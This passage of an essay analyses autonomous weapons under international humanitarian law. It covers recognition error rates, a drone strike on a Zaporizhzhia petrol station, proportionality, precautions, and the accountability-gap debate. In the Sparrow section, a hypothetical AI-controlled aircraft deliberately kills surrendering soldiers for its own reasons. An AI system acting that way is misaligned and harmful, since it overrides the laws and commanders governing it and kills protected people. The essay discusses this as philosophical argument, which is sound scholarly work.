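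No treaty sets a maximum percentage, but it is hard to see how a commander who knew these figures could claim to be directing an attack on the road at military objectives, when a flagged vehicle was as likely as not to be civilian. The same commander might well be justified in using the weapon against the armoured force. Whether the attack is lawful therefore depends on where the commander uses the weapon as well as how accurate it is, so a manufacturer's accuracy figure is of little use without an estimate of who else will be in the area.

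### How well recognition survives a change of scene

The example also assumes that error rates stay the same from place to place, but recent tests suggest they often do not. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) studied software that identifies vehicles in radar images. On a standard set of ten military vehicles, the software named the right one about 99% of the time. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a thin frame of the surrounding ground, and retrained and retested the software. It was still right 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Much of the information that separates the vehicles in these images is evidently in the ground around them.

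This shortcut fails when the ground changes. In a second set of images, showing 40 types of civilian vehicle, accuracy was 96.8% on the kinds of terrain in the training pictures and 22.8% on new kinds. Hiding the background raised accuracy on new terrain to only 30.8%. Accuracy also depended on the angle of view, averaging 57% when the radar's downward angle was 15 degrees from the nearest one in training and 26% when it was 45 degrees away.

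In one of Shaya's tests, the software had training pictures of most vehicle types from the relevant angle but lacked them for a few. It identified those few correctly only 9% of the time and mostly mistook them for the other types. An army is likely to have more pictures of enemy armour than of local tractors and delivery vans, so if the same effect carries over, a weapon could be biased towards identifying civilian vehicles as enemy armour. But Shaya tested whether software could identify a vehicle's type, and mistaking one model of lorry for another need not endanger anybody. The tests did not measure whether it could tell military vehicles from civilian ones.

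Enemies also try to deceive sensors, which the law generally allows. Article 37 lists camouflage and decoys as lawful ruses of war, although it forbids killing an enemy by pretending to be a civilian. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 kinds of military vehicle and then tested it on vehicles under foliage, netting and special camouflage materials. Its score, which combines finding a vehicle with naming it correctly, fell from 86.6 to 56.8 out of 100. The score rose to 69.9 when the researchers used an image generator to add camouflage to some of the training pictures.

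So developers can repair some of the damage if they foresee the problem. The vehicles in these photographs were mostly close up and easy to see, and the detector mainly struggled to tell similar military vehicles apart. Camouflage on a real tank is more likely to protect the tank than to lead to a civilian's death. Decoys are riskier for civilians, because a weapon that dives at a dummy tank may hit whatever is next to it.

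Test results from one place are a poor guide to performance elsewhere. *SULAND v2* (2026), a comparison of programs that find landmines in drone and robot footage, reports that the programs' ranking changed with the terrain and that larger models were not consistently more robust. Some tests also don't measure whether a program can tell military objects from civilian ones, which matters most for distinction. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) evaluated software on military imagery but put cars, buses, tanks and army trucks into a single class called "vehicle", so a program could get full marks without being able to tell a bus from a tank. Using a single class made it possible to compare programs trained on civilian pictures.

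These four studies show that a developer can't assume a rate measured on one landscape will hold on another. If the imaginary software above found only 60% of military vehicles in new terrain and wrongly flagged 10% of civilian ones, nearly 90% of the vehicles it flagged on the busy road would be civilian, compared with 4% against the armoured force. None of the studies measures how often a weapon would flag a civilian vehicle as military, and armies may have better software and unpublished tests.

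### Whether machines could do better than soldiers

People make mistakes too. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's instruments correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was diving towards them. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has used this case to argue that robots might one day respect the laws of war better than soldiers.

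Arkin's most persuasive point is that a robot does not have to protect itself. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at an approaching car because waiting could be fatal, whereas an army can accept losing a robot that waits too long. Arkin adds that robots may have better sensors, combine information faster and feel no anger or desire for revenge. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about a tenth of soldiers and Marines reported mistreating non-combatants. He claims only that robots might do better than people, not that they would be perfect.

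Michael Schmitt, an American expert on the law of war, makes a more limited legal argument that does not depend on future technology. Some battlefields have no civilians, so a weapon with only modest powers of recognition could lawfully attack tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping lanes. He concludes that it makes no sense to call all autonomous weapons unlawful. The United States argued in a 2018 working paper for the Geneva expert group that autonomous functions can reduce harm to civilians, for example by guiding munitions more accurately or making them deactivate themselves.

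Critics often reply that distinction requires more than accurate observation. Winter (2020), in *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction*, accepts that machines may observe better than people but argues that they lack the judgement, based on situational awareness, that the rule also requires. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges arguments of this type, including the claim that machines can never comply with the law because they lack human understanding. In *Beyond the Ban*, he and Lena Trabucco judge the weapons by comparison with human soldiers.

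The law does not require a weapon to understand what a civilian is, provided that the people using it can ensure that it doesn't attack any. Comparing its performance with a soldier's is fair, but doing better than a soldier is not the legal standard. Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, so an army that could keep a person watching the video may not be able to excuse itself by showing that tired conscripts would have done worse.

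Arkin's argument also depends on armies choosing to build cautious weapons. A robot that can hold its fire will do so only if somebody has set it to, and a commander who is short of time or drones may prefer one that attacks on a weak match. Robots' mistakes may also be less varied than human ones. If one soldier confuses ambulances with troop carriers, another may not, but every copy of a program will make the same mistake until someone corrects it.

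Several of the benefits on the American list do not require a machine to choose the target. Better guidance and self-deactivation would work just as well if an operator chose it, and a decision-support system could give the operator the same help with recognition. But this requires a communications link, which the Molniya's developers apparently gave up to avoid jamming.

The case for greater precision is therefore strongest for recognisable military equipment in places with few civilians. It is much weaker for people, and for objects that are military only because of how they are used.

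### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

A petrol station belongs to the second group. Meduza and The Insider report that operators sent the drone to a particular station. The legal position depends on whether that station was supplying the Russian army's opponents, which none of the published accounts establishes.

If the station served only civilians, it was a civilian object, and sending an armed drone to attack it broke Article 52. This would be true however well the software performed, because the propane tank was not a lawful target. The crash into the apartment building would not excuse the people who launched the drone, since they had already directed an act of violence at a civilian object. They might argue that they honestly believed the station was fuelling the army. A court would then examine what information they had and whether it was good enough to overcome the presumption of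 civilian use.

If Ukrainian military vehicles had regularly filled up there, however, the station could have been a military objective by use, provided that the fuel made an effective contribution to military action and destroying the supply offered a definite advantage at the time. An occasional soldier buying petrol would probably not be enough. The choice of a propane tank might also need explaining, because most heavy military vehicles run on diesel and the developers may have chosen propane tanks because they explode. An attacker would have to show that the tank helped make the station a military objective, or that hitting the tank was a way to destroy the part of the station that did.

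If the station was a lawful target, the attack could have satisfied distinction even though three civilians died, as long as the operators could direct the drone at that station and not just at the first tank it came across. Its lawfulness would then depend on whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive and whether the attackers took proper precautions.

The wider pattern makes the first assumption more plausible. According to bne IntelliNews' *Russia hits over 200 Ukrainian petrol stations in June-July campaign* (2026), which cites a CNN investigation, Russia was hitting roughly three petrol stations a day that summer, and the acting mayor of Zaporizhzhia counted 54 such strikes in her city. Some strikes were far from any fighting. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian drone attacks make stopping for gas in Ukraine a deadly gamble* reports that on 3 July a drone struck a station at Pyriatyn,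 hundreds of kilometres behind the front, and injured six people, including a Swedish aid volunteer waiting for a pump.

Ukraine's army needs fuel, and some of these stations may have supplied it. The United States holds that an army may attack objects that economically sustain the enemy's war effort. That view would help a government defend a campaign against fuel supplies, but the ICRC and many other states reject it. Even under the American view, each station would have to meet the test individually. A campaign that treated petrol stations as targets simply because they were petrol stations would violate distinction, whether pilots or software guided the drones.

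## Proportionality and precautions: weighing and limiting civilian harm

If the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was supplying Ukraine's army, it may have been a lawful target even with civilians filling their cars there. An attack can be lawful under IHL even if it kills civilians. But IHL forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and it requires attackers to take practical steps to limit harm to civilians.

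### The terms of the rule

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I bans attacks that may be expected to cause incidental civilian deaths, injuries or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires planners to refrain from launching such attacks. The ICRC considers the rule customary law, so it also binds states that have not joined the Protocol.

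Harm counts as expected if the attacker could reasonably foresee it when deciding to attack. The ICRC includes indirect harm, with no fixed limit of time or distance. If a strike on a power station is likely to cut off a hospital's water supply, the expected harm includes the patient deaths that may result.

It is less clear how to treat unlikely disasters. A 2% chance of killing fifty people and the certainty of killing one both average out to one death, but few commanders would consider them the same risk. The Protocol contains no rule for comparing them. This matters for autonomous weapons because many of the outcomes people fear from them are unlikely but very bad.

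Incidental harm is harm to civilians whom the attacker is not targeting. Targeting a civilian is unlawful whatever the military advantage, so the proportionality test does not apply. Harm to enemy soldiers does not count as incidental harm.

Whether civilian harm is "excessive" depends on the military advantage expected, and the Protocol gives no ratio. Ten civilian deaths would be excessive in an attack on one lorry but might not be in an attack on a headquarters directing an offensive. That advantage must also be concrete and direct, which the ICRC takes to mean substantial and relatively close. A hope that fuel shortages will eventually weaken Ukraine's will to fight would be too remote.

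States disagree about how broadly to assess military advantage. Ten of them, including the United Kingdom, France and Germany, have declared that it means the advantage from an attack considered as a whole. The ICRC accepts this only if the whole is a finite event with defined limits. In its example, autonomous weapons attack several radars as part of an operation to destroy an enemy's air defences, and the user may judge each strike by what it contributes to that operation. If the strikes are not connected in this way, the user must justify each one separately.

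### Judging the decision, not the result

The best-known test of proportionality comes from the trial of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops besieged Sarajevo from 1992 to 1994. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted him over a campaign of shelling and sniping against the city's inhabitants. According to the tribunal's digest of the judgment, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the judges asked whether a sensible and fairly well-informed person in the attacker's position, drawing properly on what was known at the time, could have foreseen excessive losses among civilians. Lawyers often call this the reasonable commander standard.

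Under this test, a court asks what a reasonable person would have concluded from the information the commander had. A commander can rely on not knowing what a vital report contained if the staff never received it, but not if the commander had it and didn't read it. A sincere belief that destroying a lorry justifies killing a hundred civilians does not excuse the commander either.

The judges stressed that the rule concerns expected harm and anticipated advantage rather than the attack's actual results. They cited Germany's statement, on ratifying the Protocol, that nobody should judge a commander with hindsight. Killing a family whose presence nobody could have known about does not make an attack disproportionate, while a reckless attack on a crowded street is unlawful even if the shell fails to explode.

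One incident in the case was the shelling of a football match in a Sarajevo suburb in June 1993. Half of the victims were soldiers, but according to the ICTY digest, the judges concluded that whoever planned the attack must clearly have expected excessive harm to civilians.

The same reasoning applies to the Zaporizhzhia strike. Three people died when the drone hit a wall, but a court would ask what the Russian planners should have expected when they launched it. If the drone had worked as intended, it would have blown up a propane tank beside customers and an apartment building, possibly killing more people than the crash did. The assessment should include the harm expected from that explosion, even though it never happened.

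The risk of a crash also counts in the proportionality assessment if the planners had reason to foresee one. According to Ukraine, Russia had been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Meduza reports that they arrived in large waves. The army may therefore have had two months of flights to learn from, although without a video link it would have needed other ways to find out what had gone wrong. If it knew that the drones often hit buildings, a reasonable commander would have taken that danger into account. Ignorance would be a poor excuse for flying them over a city if the army had made no effort to find out.

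### Whether software can make the comparison

A common argument against autonomous weapons is that machines cannot judge proportionality at all. One reason is that civilian harm and military advantage, the two things being compared, have no common unit. Armies already use software to estimate how many people a bomb is likely to kill in a building, and a weapon could carry similar software. But there is no standard measure for weighing a child's life against the destruction of a bridge, so a programmer who wanted the weapon to complete the comparison would have to invent one.

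This objection is weaker than it appears, because human commanders have no exchange rate either, and the law still requires them to reach an answer. Armies even use numbers to help them do so. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for strikes expected to kill 30 or more civilians. They had to refer the hardest cases to a senior person who could ask questions and refuse, but the figure did not define what was excessive. Software can easily apply a numerical limit, but someone still has to decide whether the limit makes sense for a particular target.

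Military advantage is the bigger difficulty, because it depends on plans and events that the weapon's sensors cannot detect. Destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage just before enemy tanks are due to cross it and almost none once they have retreated, but the bridge looks the same both times. The ICRC likewise notes that destroying identical objects may bring very different advantages as the wider battle changes. Headquarters could send updates to a weapon with a radio link, but the Molniya had no way to receive them.

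Another argument rests on the wording of Article 57, quoted in Queguiner's review of the attacker's duties for the ICRC's journal. The article instructs "those who plan or decide upon an attack", a phrase that does not cover a drone. Some lawyers answer that the article requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it, and that future weapons may perform it as well as people do.

This reply may be right about the analysis, but the planner would still have the duty to refrain from an excessive attack. A planner can rely on a staff officer's casualty estimate, and could presumably rely on a program's if there were good evidence that it was accurate. If the estimate proves badly wrong, the planner would be judged under the Galić test by whether a reasonable person would have trusted it.

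### Assessing the attack in advance

A more practical reply is that a commander can make the comparison before launch, so the machine doesn't have to. The commander decides that destroying a certain type of target, in a certain place and period, would justify the civilian harm expected there, and confines the weapon to that place and period. The weapon then only has to detect a target of that type. This is fairly easy when the target is a warship far from shipping lanes or a radar on an uninhabited hill.

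The ICRC also thinks that the assessment has to happen before activation, and that users must make sure every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. They must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes after launch. The ICRC argues that nobody can do this unless strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small. Gisel warned at the August briefing that a weapon might meet "a situation that would not have been anticipated", according to UN Geneva's *UN chief, Red Cross renew call for rules on autonomous weapons*.

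The ICRC's "every possible strike" requirement sounds stricter than the Galić test, but probably differs little from it in practice. Under the Galić test, a commander need only consider what a reasonable person could have expected, and the ICRC also limits its requirement to what is reasonably foreseeable. How much a commander can foresee depends heavily on how long the weapon is active and how much ground it covers.

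### How the risk grows with time

Suppose a commander checks that nobody is in a weapon's blast area and then launches it. Each minute after the check, there is a 2% chance that a civilian walks in. The chance that at least one has entered after *t* minutes is 1 − 0.98^*t*, or about 10% after 5 minutes and 45% after 30.

These figures overstate the chance that the weapon will hit someone, because people also leave. Suppose only one civilian is there at a time and has a 10% chance of leaving in each minute after entering. The last column of the table then gives the chance that someone is there when the weapon strikes.

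| Minutes since the check | A civilian has entered at some point | A civilian is there at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 8% |
| 30 | 45% | 16% |
| 60 | 70% | 17% |

The last column almost stops rising after half an hour because by then the chance that a civilian is present is about the same as if the commander had never checked the road. A commander relying on having seen an empty road therefore has to strike soon afterwards. Someone planning a longer operation needs to know how busy the road usually is.

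Whether the attack is lawful also depends on the military value of the target. A 16% chance of killing one person might be acceptable to destroy a radar that is guiding missiles, but not to destroy an empty lorry. The invented rate of 2% a minute would be far too low for an open petrol station in a city, where a new customer may arrive every minute or two. The planners would learn very little from checking such a station before launch, and would have to assume that civilians would be there when the drone arrived.

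Limiting how long a weapon stays active keeps the strike close in time to the information on which it is based. States applied this idea in 1907, when they agreed to ban unanchored naval contact mines unless the mines became harmless within an hour of the user losing control of them. The right limit for an autonomous weapon depends on where it is used, because ten minutes above a shopping street may be much more dangerous than a day in an empty stretch of sea.

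### Area and number of strikes

A larger search area makes it harder to know the risk to civilians at the place where the weapon will strike. Suppose the weapon might find a target at any of ten places. At nine of them, the chance of a civilian entering is 1% a minute, and at the tenth, next to a bus stop, it is 11%. The average is 2% a minute, but after 30 minutes the chance that a civilian has entered is about 26% at each quiet place and 97% at the bus stop.

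A commander who relied on the average would badly underestimate the danger at the bus stop. The weapon might go to any of the ten, so a strike at the bus stop has to be lawful too. The obvious remedy is to exclude the bus stop from the search area, but somebody has to know it is there. A larger area is more likely to contain such places, and the commander is less likely to know about all of them.

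The number of strikes also matters. If a weapon makes ten strikes, each with a 10% chance of harming a civilian, the chance that at least one will do so is roughly 65%. This doesn't make the operation unlawful, since every army that fights a long campaign accumulates a similar risk through attacks that may each be lawful. But the military advantage of further strikes can shrink while the risk to civilians stays the same. The first four strikes might disable an air-defence network, leaving little reason for the other six. A limit of four would require a person to reassess before continuing.

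It would also make it harder to hide bad strikes among good ones. If a user could add unrelated strikes together, the value of destroying one important radar might appear to excuse hitting several worthless lorries beside people's homes. The ICRC insists on a real connection between the strikes to prevent this.

The ICRC would go further and confine autonomous weapons to situations with no civilians or civilian objects present. This rule, which it proposes for a new treaty, would remove most of the need to weigh civilian harm. The existing rule allows an attack that the commander expects to harm civilians, as long as the harm would not be excessive. The draft elements, provisions drawn up by an expert group in Geneva, are closer to existing law. The ICRC notes that they would ban the use of autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires.

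### Precautions before launch

An attack can be proportionate and still break the rules on precautions. Suppose a commander expects a strike on an ammunition store to kill two civilians, which would not be excessive. If the commander could easily wait an hour until the two had gone home, the law would require the commander to do so.

Article 57 of the Protocol sets out most of these duties, though Queguiner does not treat its list as exhaustive. They generally require only what is feasible, which the ICRC defines as what is practically possible in the circumstances, taking account of both humanitarian and military considerations. An army doesn't have to lose an aircraft to get a better photograph, but it can't skip a check because it is inconvenient. Some states have declared that certain precautions bind only officers above a given level of command. That could matter for cheap drones, which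 a small team might launch without a senior officer considering the particular attack.

Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. For the Molniya strike, planners had to establish before launch whether the station was supplying the army, because the drone could not be used to check on arrival. Planners must keep their information up to date until launch and, where feasible, during the attack. Jaura argues that faster warfare leaves less time for verification and legal assessment. This is a serious problem when a crew has seconds to stop an incoming missile, but much less so when planners are attacking a fixed target such as a building.

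Attackers must also choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse an army from precautions that would have been feasible with a different weapon. If a piloted drone could have done the same job and allowed someone to stop the attack, the planners may have been obliged to use it. The timing of an attack can also reduce harm, since a petrol station, for example, usually has far fewer customers at three in the morning.

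When several targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. This rule is hard to follow with a weapon that attacks the first match it finds. A drone sent to hit any warehouse in a district will hit the first one it encounters, unless someone has excluded the warehouses where a strike would put civilians at greater risk or written software that ranks them by that risk. The same would apply to several propane tanks at one station, if one stood behind a wall and another next to the shop.

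Finally, attackers must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. An attacker who doesn't know where or when a weapon will strike can give only a vague warning, which people may not know how to act on. The ICRC says this duty too could require an army to choose another weapon. At Zaporizhzhia the planners knew the place and probably the approximate time. The petrol station could not be moved, but a warning might have helped Ukraine shoot down the drone. The Russian side could therefore argue that circumstances did not permit one. None of the published accounts mentions a Russian warning, and Ukrainian air-raid sirens would not count as one.

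### Cancelling an attack nobody can reach

Under Article 57(2)(b), attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is unlawful or that the attack would cause excessive harm. If a school bus had pulled into the petrol station two minutes before the drone arrived, the attack might well have become disproportionate. Even if someone on the Russian side had seen the bus, they could not have stopped the drone, because it had no radio.

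In that case, one could argue that the operators broke no duty after launch. The ICRC describes the duty to cancel as a duty to do everything feasible, and the operators could not recall this drone. If nobody was watching the station, the change would not have become apparent to anyone either.

That may be correct, but it can't be the whole answer, because an army could then free itself from the duty by removing the radio. The better view is that the loss of control counts against the choice of weapon. Before launch, the planners had to ask whether they could feasibly use a drone that someone could stop. If they could not, they had to allow for anything foreseeable during the flight. The ICRC similarly argues that the duty to minimise harm may in some circumstances require an army to choose an autonomous weapon that allows rapid intervention over one that does not.

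Russia had a military reason for leaving out the radio, since a drone that is jammed and never arrives brings no advantage. But Russia was testing fibre-optic Molniyas that summer, which a pilot could have controlled with no radio signal to jam. It is not publicly known whether the crews in Zaporizhzhia had any, or whether the cable was long enough to reach the station. If both were true, jamming would be a weak excuse.

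Software that looks for tanks could also look for people, and cancel the attack if it found any nearby. Jaura thinks a drone able to break off when civilians appear would be safer than a weapon nobody can recall. None of the published accounts mentions such a check on the Molniya. Even with one, the drone might miss someone under the station's canopy. It would also need somewhere safe to go after breaking off an attack over a city, because it would still be carrying explosives.

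The ICRC would not treat such a feature as enough to satisfy the duty of precaution. It wants a person to be able to monitor the situation and deactivate an autonomous weapon in time. For weapons that don't allow this, it calls for an effective mechanism that destroys or disarms them, plus a backup that switches them off once they no longer serve their military purpose. These features would help if a drone got lost on the way, but they would do little to protect customers at the petrol station if it arrived on time and found the tank it was targeting.

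Even with a live link, an operator may have too little time to act. On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia with a guided bomb. NATO's commander, Wesley Clark, said that the officer guiding the bomb saw a passenger train enter the picture less than a second before impact. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the bridge, and it also hit the train. At least ten people died. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor recommended against an investigation, but its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless in releasing the second bomb.

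Nobody could have cancelled the first strike at Grdelica, but the crew had seen the train before the second and had a chance to call it off. If an autonomous weapon were programmed to hit the same bridge twice with no link to its user, nobody would have that chance. Any fault would lie in the decision to order two strikes without a pause between them.

### Missiles that cannot be recalled

Armies have long used weapons they can't call back. An artillery shell may take a minute to land, and a cruise missile fired from hundreds of kilometres away can take an hour. Some newer cruise missiles can receive instructions in flight. Many weapons can't, but IHL has never banned them for that reason. The figures in the table would also apply to a missile with a 30-minute flight.

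But the missile's user knows what it is aimed at. The planners can study the surroundings, count the homes within range of the blast and time the launch so that the missile arrives when few people are nearby. They can still be wrong about who is there, but they are assessing one place at one time. If an autonomous weapon may search a district for three hours, its user has to make the same assessment for every place where the weapon might find a target during those three hours.

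Target selection by the weapon can also reduce harm. An ordinary missile will hit a depot even if the army has removed its stores and refugees have moved in. A weapon that checks its target could abort the strike if the target no longer matched the profile, but only if its sensors and software could detect the change. Autonomy can therefore make an attack more or less dangerous to civilians, depending partly on whether developers use it to widen the choice of targets or to add a final check on a target that a person has already chosen.

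The two kinds of weapon may become harder to tell apart. According to The Insider, Ukraine's military intelligence reported in August 2026 that it had found a Jetson Orin, the same small computer as in the Molniyas, in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. The computer might select targets or only help the missile navigate, and its presence does not show which.

For proportionality, the Zaporizhzhia drone was closer to an ordinary missile than to a weapon that searches a district for targets. Its operators knew which station it was flying to and could estimate when it would arrive. They did not know which tank the software would select, but they could have assessed the danger from all the tanks there. They could also have foreseen customers on the forecourt and people in the apartment building next to it. The expected harm, if excessive, was already excessive before the software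 selected a tank.

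## The argument that no one can be held responsible

People planned the Zaporizhzhia strike, so there are people to blame if it was unlawful. But some philosophers and campaigners argue that autonomous weapons could create an accountability gap, in which a weapon causes unlawful harm and no person or body can properly be held to account for it.

### Four different problems

The phrase can refer to at least four problems. It can mean that nobody morally deserves blame, or that no court could convict anybody, usually because nobody had the knowledge or intention that the crime requires. It can also mean that no state has a duty to repair the harm, for instance by compensating the victims, or that someone is responsible but investigators cannot find out who or cannot prove it.

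One strike can raise some of these problems without the others. Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a school bus after its commander ignored an engineer's warning about buses. Most people would blame the commander. A court might still acquit if the crime required intent and the commander sincerely believed the engineer was wrong. The government might owe the families compensation whatever the verdict. If the engineer gave the warning in conversation and nobody wrote it down, investigators may never learn of it.

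The August appeal is mainly about the practical problem, since it warns only that responsibility will become harder to establish. Both individuals and states can breach the rules, so the warning applies to proving a crime and to proving that a state must make reparation. The claim that nobody deserves blame is much stronger, and philosophers have debated it for two decades.

### Sparrow's argument

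The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 in a discussion of machines in general, especially those that keep learning while in use. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does because they can control or at least predict its behavior, but a learning machine can change the rules it acts on. Matthias concluded that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them (quoted in Himmelreich, *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, 2019). He did not think giving up such machines was realistic. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, made a similar argument about weapons in 2007 and concluded that armies should not use them.

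Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI knows that they want to surrender and kills them deliberately, for its own reasons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too much of a burden, or in revenge for the destruction of other robots. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when there is no pilot.

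His argument starts from the premise that fighting a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, especially those of civilians. He writes that an army treats people "like vermin" if it kills them without anyone accepting responsibility, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He adds that the rules about whom soldiers may attack make sense only if they apply to identifiable people, and that without such people nobody could prosecute war crimes.

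Sparrow then considers who might be responsible. The programmers may have told the army about the weapon's limitations, in which case the army accepted the risk by using it. If the weapon learns from experience, it may also make choices its programmers could not predict or control. Sparrow thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The next candidate is the commander. Sparrow accepts that an officer who orders an attack is responsible if an artillery shell lands in the wrong place or a weapon is merely unreliable. But he thinks that when a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it, so the more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it is to punish the officer.

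The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow assumes that punishment must make the offender suffer, and he does not expect any machine in the foreseeable future to suffer in a way that would satisfy a grieving relative. If a machine could, it would have a moral claim on us much as a human soldier does, and the army would gain little by sending it to war in a soldier's place.

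He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. An army could simply declare the commander responsible, but it would risk treating its own officer unfairly to get justice for the enemy's dead.

This argument does not apply to all autonomous weapons. Sparrow says the autonomous weapons that existed when he wrote were comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. The Molniya apparently had a stored list of objects to look for, and there are no reports that it set its own aims or learned from its missions. By Sparrow's reasoning, the people who launched it would therefore remain responsible. But he also thinks a version of the problem arises when a fighter pilot has to trust a computer's judgement about which aircraft are hostile, so his argument could extend to some decision-support systems.

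### Whether every death needs someone to blame

Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in just wars, and he does not claim that someone is responsible for every death. He objects only to weapons whose nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible. Simpson and Müller (2015) argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that this is the wrong test, and that it matters more whether a weapon distributes risk fairly.

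Simpson and Müller begin with the example of a bridge. If a driver takes a seven-ton lorry over a bridge with a five-ton limit and it collapses, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the engineer used too much sand in the concrete, the engineer and probably the inspector are to blame. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, there may be nobody to blame, because making it strong enough to survive would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere. A system's "tolerance level", in their terms, is how reliable it ought to be.

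A weapon's tolerance level would include how reliably it must avoid attacking civilians. Governments would have to set and enforce the standard, engineers to build the weapon to meet it, and commanders to use it only in the conditions it was designed for. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone fulfilled their duties, the weapon might still attack, say, one civilian for every hundred combatants, and nobody would be to blame. Simpson and Müller admit this gap in blame but deny that it makes the weapon wrong to use.

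One objection is that an army using robots protects its own soldiers while leaving enemy civilians in danger. Simpson and Müller answer with an example developed from the work of the philosopher James Lenman. In it, each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, and a government can choose between several ways of reducing the risk.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
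|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Help everyone equally | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Help most people and endanger the rest | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| Help everyone, but some more than others | No risk for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |

Endangering a minority saves more lives than helping everyone equally, but the million people in that minority become five times as likely to die as before and could reasonably object. Nobody could make that objection to the last policy. Simpson and Müller think robots could work like the last policy, with soldiers facing no danger and enemy civilians facing less than they would from a human army. They require the weapons to endanger civilians less than an all-human force would and to keep that danger as low as the technology allows.

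The first condition would be difficult to check during a war, because nobody can observe what a human force would have done in the same battles. The average risk to civilians could also fall while the risk to some of them rose. Software might be better than soldiers at recognising most civilians but worse at recognising farmers who carry long tools. Those farmers would be like the million people whom the government endangers to help everyone else. Simpson and Müller accept that a policy must be justifiable to each person it puts at risk, so by their own standard a lower overall death toll would not be enough.

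Their theory is also strict on armies that skip testing. If Russia was trying out the Molniya over Zaporizhzhia, as Ukraine says, those responsible could hardly excuse the deaths by citing a reliability standard that nobody had yet shown the drone could meet.

Sparrow (2016) later argued in *Robots and respect* that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy combatants, or even express disrespect. Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that widely accepted weapons are no different in this regard. Simpson and Müller likewise point out that few people now consider artillery disrespectful, and expect that people will get used to robots too. But people can get used to things that are wrong, so this does little to answer Sparrow. If he is right, using these weapons would be wrong even if a commander could always be blamed, so his argument is not really about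 an accountability gap.

### What a commander controls

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children make real decisions, but they are too young to be fully responsible for them, and the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them. Sparrow thinks machines could be in a similar position for a long time. Michael Robillard argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) that it is incoherent to imagine a weapon making genuine decisions without being morally responsible for them. The comparison helps Sparrow answer him, because children seem to make genuine decisions without being morally responsible for them.

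But the comparison with child soldiers also gives Simpson and Müller their best reply to Sparrow. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that started in Uganda, abducted children and made them fight. Simpson and Müller have no doubt that the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him arm and train the children are responsible for the killings those children carried out. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who is not competent to do it, as it is to let a learner drive alone.

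They contrast this with the murder of James Bulger, a British toddler, by two ten-year-old boys in 1993. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen it, perhaps nobody was fully responsible. The parents had not armed their sons or sent them out to kill, whereas an army does both with an autonomous weapon. Sparrow's comparison of programmers to parents has a similar weakness, because nobody has to release a weapon in the way that parents have to let their children grow up.

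Kony is an extreme example, because he wanted the children to commit atrocities. Simpson and Müller do not think this affects their point, but it may limit how widely it applies. A commander who uses a thoroughly tested weapon against a lawful target is more like an examiner who passes a learner driver. We do not usually blame the examiner if that driver later crashes.

On Himmelreich's definition, a person controls an outcome if they could give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen in those situations without the order. A commander who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound therefore controls whether the compound is bombed. If the commander instead tells the weapon to patrol a region and attack lawful targets, they do not control whether it bombs a particular lorry, because in slightly different circumstances it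 might have attacked another lorry or none. They do still control whether people in the region face the risk of being bombed.

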